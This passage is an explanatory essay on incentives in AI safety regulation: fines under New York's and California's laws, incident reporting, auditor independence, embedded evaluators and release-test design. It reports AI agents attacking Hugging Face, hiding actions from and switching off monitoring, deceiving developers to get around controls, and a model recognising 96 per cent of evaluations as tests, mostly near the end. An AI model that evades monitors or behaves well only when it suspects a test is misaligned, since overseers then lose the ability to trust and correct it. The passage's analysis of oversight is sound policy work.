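where g is what it gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that someone finds out, and F is what it then loses. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $40 million by skipping a month of safety tests. If the regulator catches one such violation in four, F must be at least $160 million.

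### A fine of one million dollars

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's text of the act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even if the state detected every violation, the first fine would deter only those that gain the developer up to $1 million. If the state detected one violation in four, that limit would fall to $250,000.

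A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but the legislature cut them before the law took effect. If the state counts each failure separately, twenty violations could still cost a developer $58 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 19.

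A developer can also make the law easier to obey by promising less. The law requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, a plan for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics in detail, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. A fine for breaking promises gives it a reason to make weaker ones, although it must publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days.

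### What else a developer can lose

F also includes lawsuits, lost customers and damage to the developer's reputation. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other laws to sue OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, adds that he wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

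A fine F equal to the gain g from a violation deters it only if detection is certain. If the state catches half of all violations, the fine has to be at least twice the gain.

Reputation can matter much more than fines, particularly when a developer decides whether to report an incident. Suppose reporting an incident would cost the developer $20 million in lost business. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, it loses the $20 million and pays a $1 million fine. Hiding is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If customers would withdraw another $60 million of business because of the cover-up, a 25 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make reporting cheaper.

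The chance that an incident will be discovered is hard to estimate because no one can count the ones that stay hidden. AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

### When a developer must report

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The two states' rules are similar, as a comparison of New York's text with AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) shows:

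| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | An office under the state's financial regulator | Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| First anonymised public summary | From January 2028 | From January 2027 |

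California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Neither deadline would have helped in July, in the days before OpenAI realised that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A developer that monitors its models poorly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. The duty to report therefore does little to address the hidden action of poor monitoring.

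Both laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes. A catastrophe is a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, in which no one was hurt, would probably count only as this kind of deception, and a developer could dispute whether it did.

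Neither state releases individual reports under its public-records law. Confidentiality makes honest reporting less costly, because a developer can report an incident without losing $20 million of business. But if customers never hear about the incident, the fear of losing them gives the developer less reason to be careful.

California tries to raise the chance of detection by protecting employees who work on these risks from punishment for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Outside groups also watch developers. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers one group's allegation that OpenAI violated SB 53, which the company denies.

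### An auditor that the developer pays

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. From January 2028, large developers must hire a third party each year to check whether they comply with the rules on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The maximum fines are the same as New York's.

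On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

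The accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) says the accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that no deadline has been set for the auditors. Without penalties, only the reaction of the public, customers and the government could deter a company from breaking its promise.

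An auditor is a second agent with its own interests. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole studied a principal who relies on a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of what the agent is hiding, and can conceal that proof but not forge it. The agent is willing to pay the supervisor to conceal the proof, up to the amount the agent would lose if it came out.

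Suppose an honest report would cost a developer $50 million. The developer would then pay the auditor up to that amount to hide the evidence, but each dollar of a secret payment is worth only 20 cents to the auditor because the payment is risky and hard to disguise. The principal therefore has to reward the auditor with at least $10 million for reporting the evidence. If the principal doubles the developer's penalty, the reward must double too. The principal can also reduce what the developer gains from hiding evidence, but this may weaken the developer's incentives to work well.

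A developer can reward a favorable report with future business instead of a bribe. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from a client and expects to lose the client after an unfavorable report. If the auditor values each year's profit at 0.8 times the previous year's, the future business is worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = $8 million today. If checks expose one false report in ten, exposure must cost the auditor at least $80 million to deter false reports. Illinois's ban on financial interests stops the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the developer still chooses which auditor to hire next year.

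### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. The plants normally choose and pay the auditor.

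The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly moved about half of the plants to a new audit system for two years and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, auditors were assigned to plants at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee, so their reports could not win or lose them business. Independent technical staff also repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

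Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but 59 per cent exceeded it in back-checks. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors.

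The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. An honest report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The method would also be harder to use for AI. The Gujarat auditors compared a physical measurement with a fixed limit, and a second team could easily repeat the measurement. An AI auditor has to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so there are few auditors to assign at random.

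Paying auditors from a central fund would be easier to arrange. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the RAISE Act, and a state could raise money for auditors in the same way.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff. In November, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

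The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with Apollo's at OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the company provides | Computers, offices and internal systems | Selected models, data, tools and computing power |
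| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

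Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though a bank does not choose its examiners. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But even an unpaid evaluator may depend on the company for access, which research groups value and the company can decline to renew. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so Goodfire will work partly as an adviser to the company it assesses.

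Critics think OpenAI's evaluators have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

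An earlier trial shows that such access can be useful. In July and August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI. The researchers found several weaknesses in its monitoring system, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

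The right to disclose that a report has been redacted matters because a redaction is itself evidence. Suppose a company removes half of the unfavourable findings from a report and a tenth of the favourable ones. A visible redaction is then evidence of an unfavourable finding, with a likelihood ratio of 5, so the company has a reason to redact sparingly. That reason disappears if readers can't tell that anything is missing.

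### How strict should a release test be?

The New York and California laws require developers to publish risk assessments when they release a model, but do not require the model to pass a test. If a regulator did set a test, the C/R rule from drug trials would suggest how strict to make it. Suppose testing costs the developer $10 million and release is worth $5 billion. An unsafe model should then pass at most

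10 million/5 billion = 0.2 per cent

of the time. With a 5 per cent test, a developer that knew its model was unsafe would still expect to gain 0.05 × 5,000 − 10 = $240 million by submitting it.

The rule limits the developer's expected profit but takes no account of the harm. Regulators can withdraw a dangerous drug and patients can stop taking it, but no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it may do harm long after it stops earning money. If an unsafe model would cause $1 trillion of damage and had a 0.2 per cent chance of passing the test, each one submitted would cause $2 billion of damage on average. A developer who knew its model was unsafe would only break even by submitting it, but one who was less sure would expect a profit, as with drugs.

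A developer may also gain by repeating the test with an unsafe model. Much of the $10 million may go on designing the test, so that running it again costs only $100,000. Each further attempt would then gain the developer $9.9 million on average. The regulator would have to cut the pass rate for unsafe models to 0.002 per cent per attempt to remove that gain. The developer can also retrain the model between attempts, which may teach it to pass the test without making it safe.

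The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real situations, and the regulator approves a model only if it completes 619 independent test scenarios without misbehaving. The unsafe model would pass about 0.2 per cent of the time. But if it recognised 96 per cent of the scenarios as tests and behaved well in those, it would pass 78 per cent of the time. The regulator would need about 15,500 scenarios to bring the pass rate back down to 0.2 per cent.

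The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The 96 per cent figure does not mean that the model would have behaved worse if it had been less suspicious.

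A model is less likely to suspect a test during ordinary work, and Apollo will examine records of such work to see whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert controls while employees were using them. These records may also be incomplete. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI found in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.
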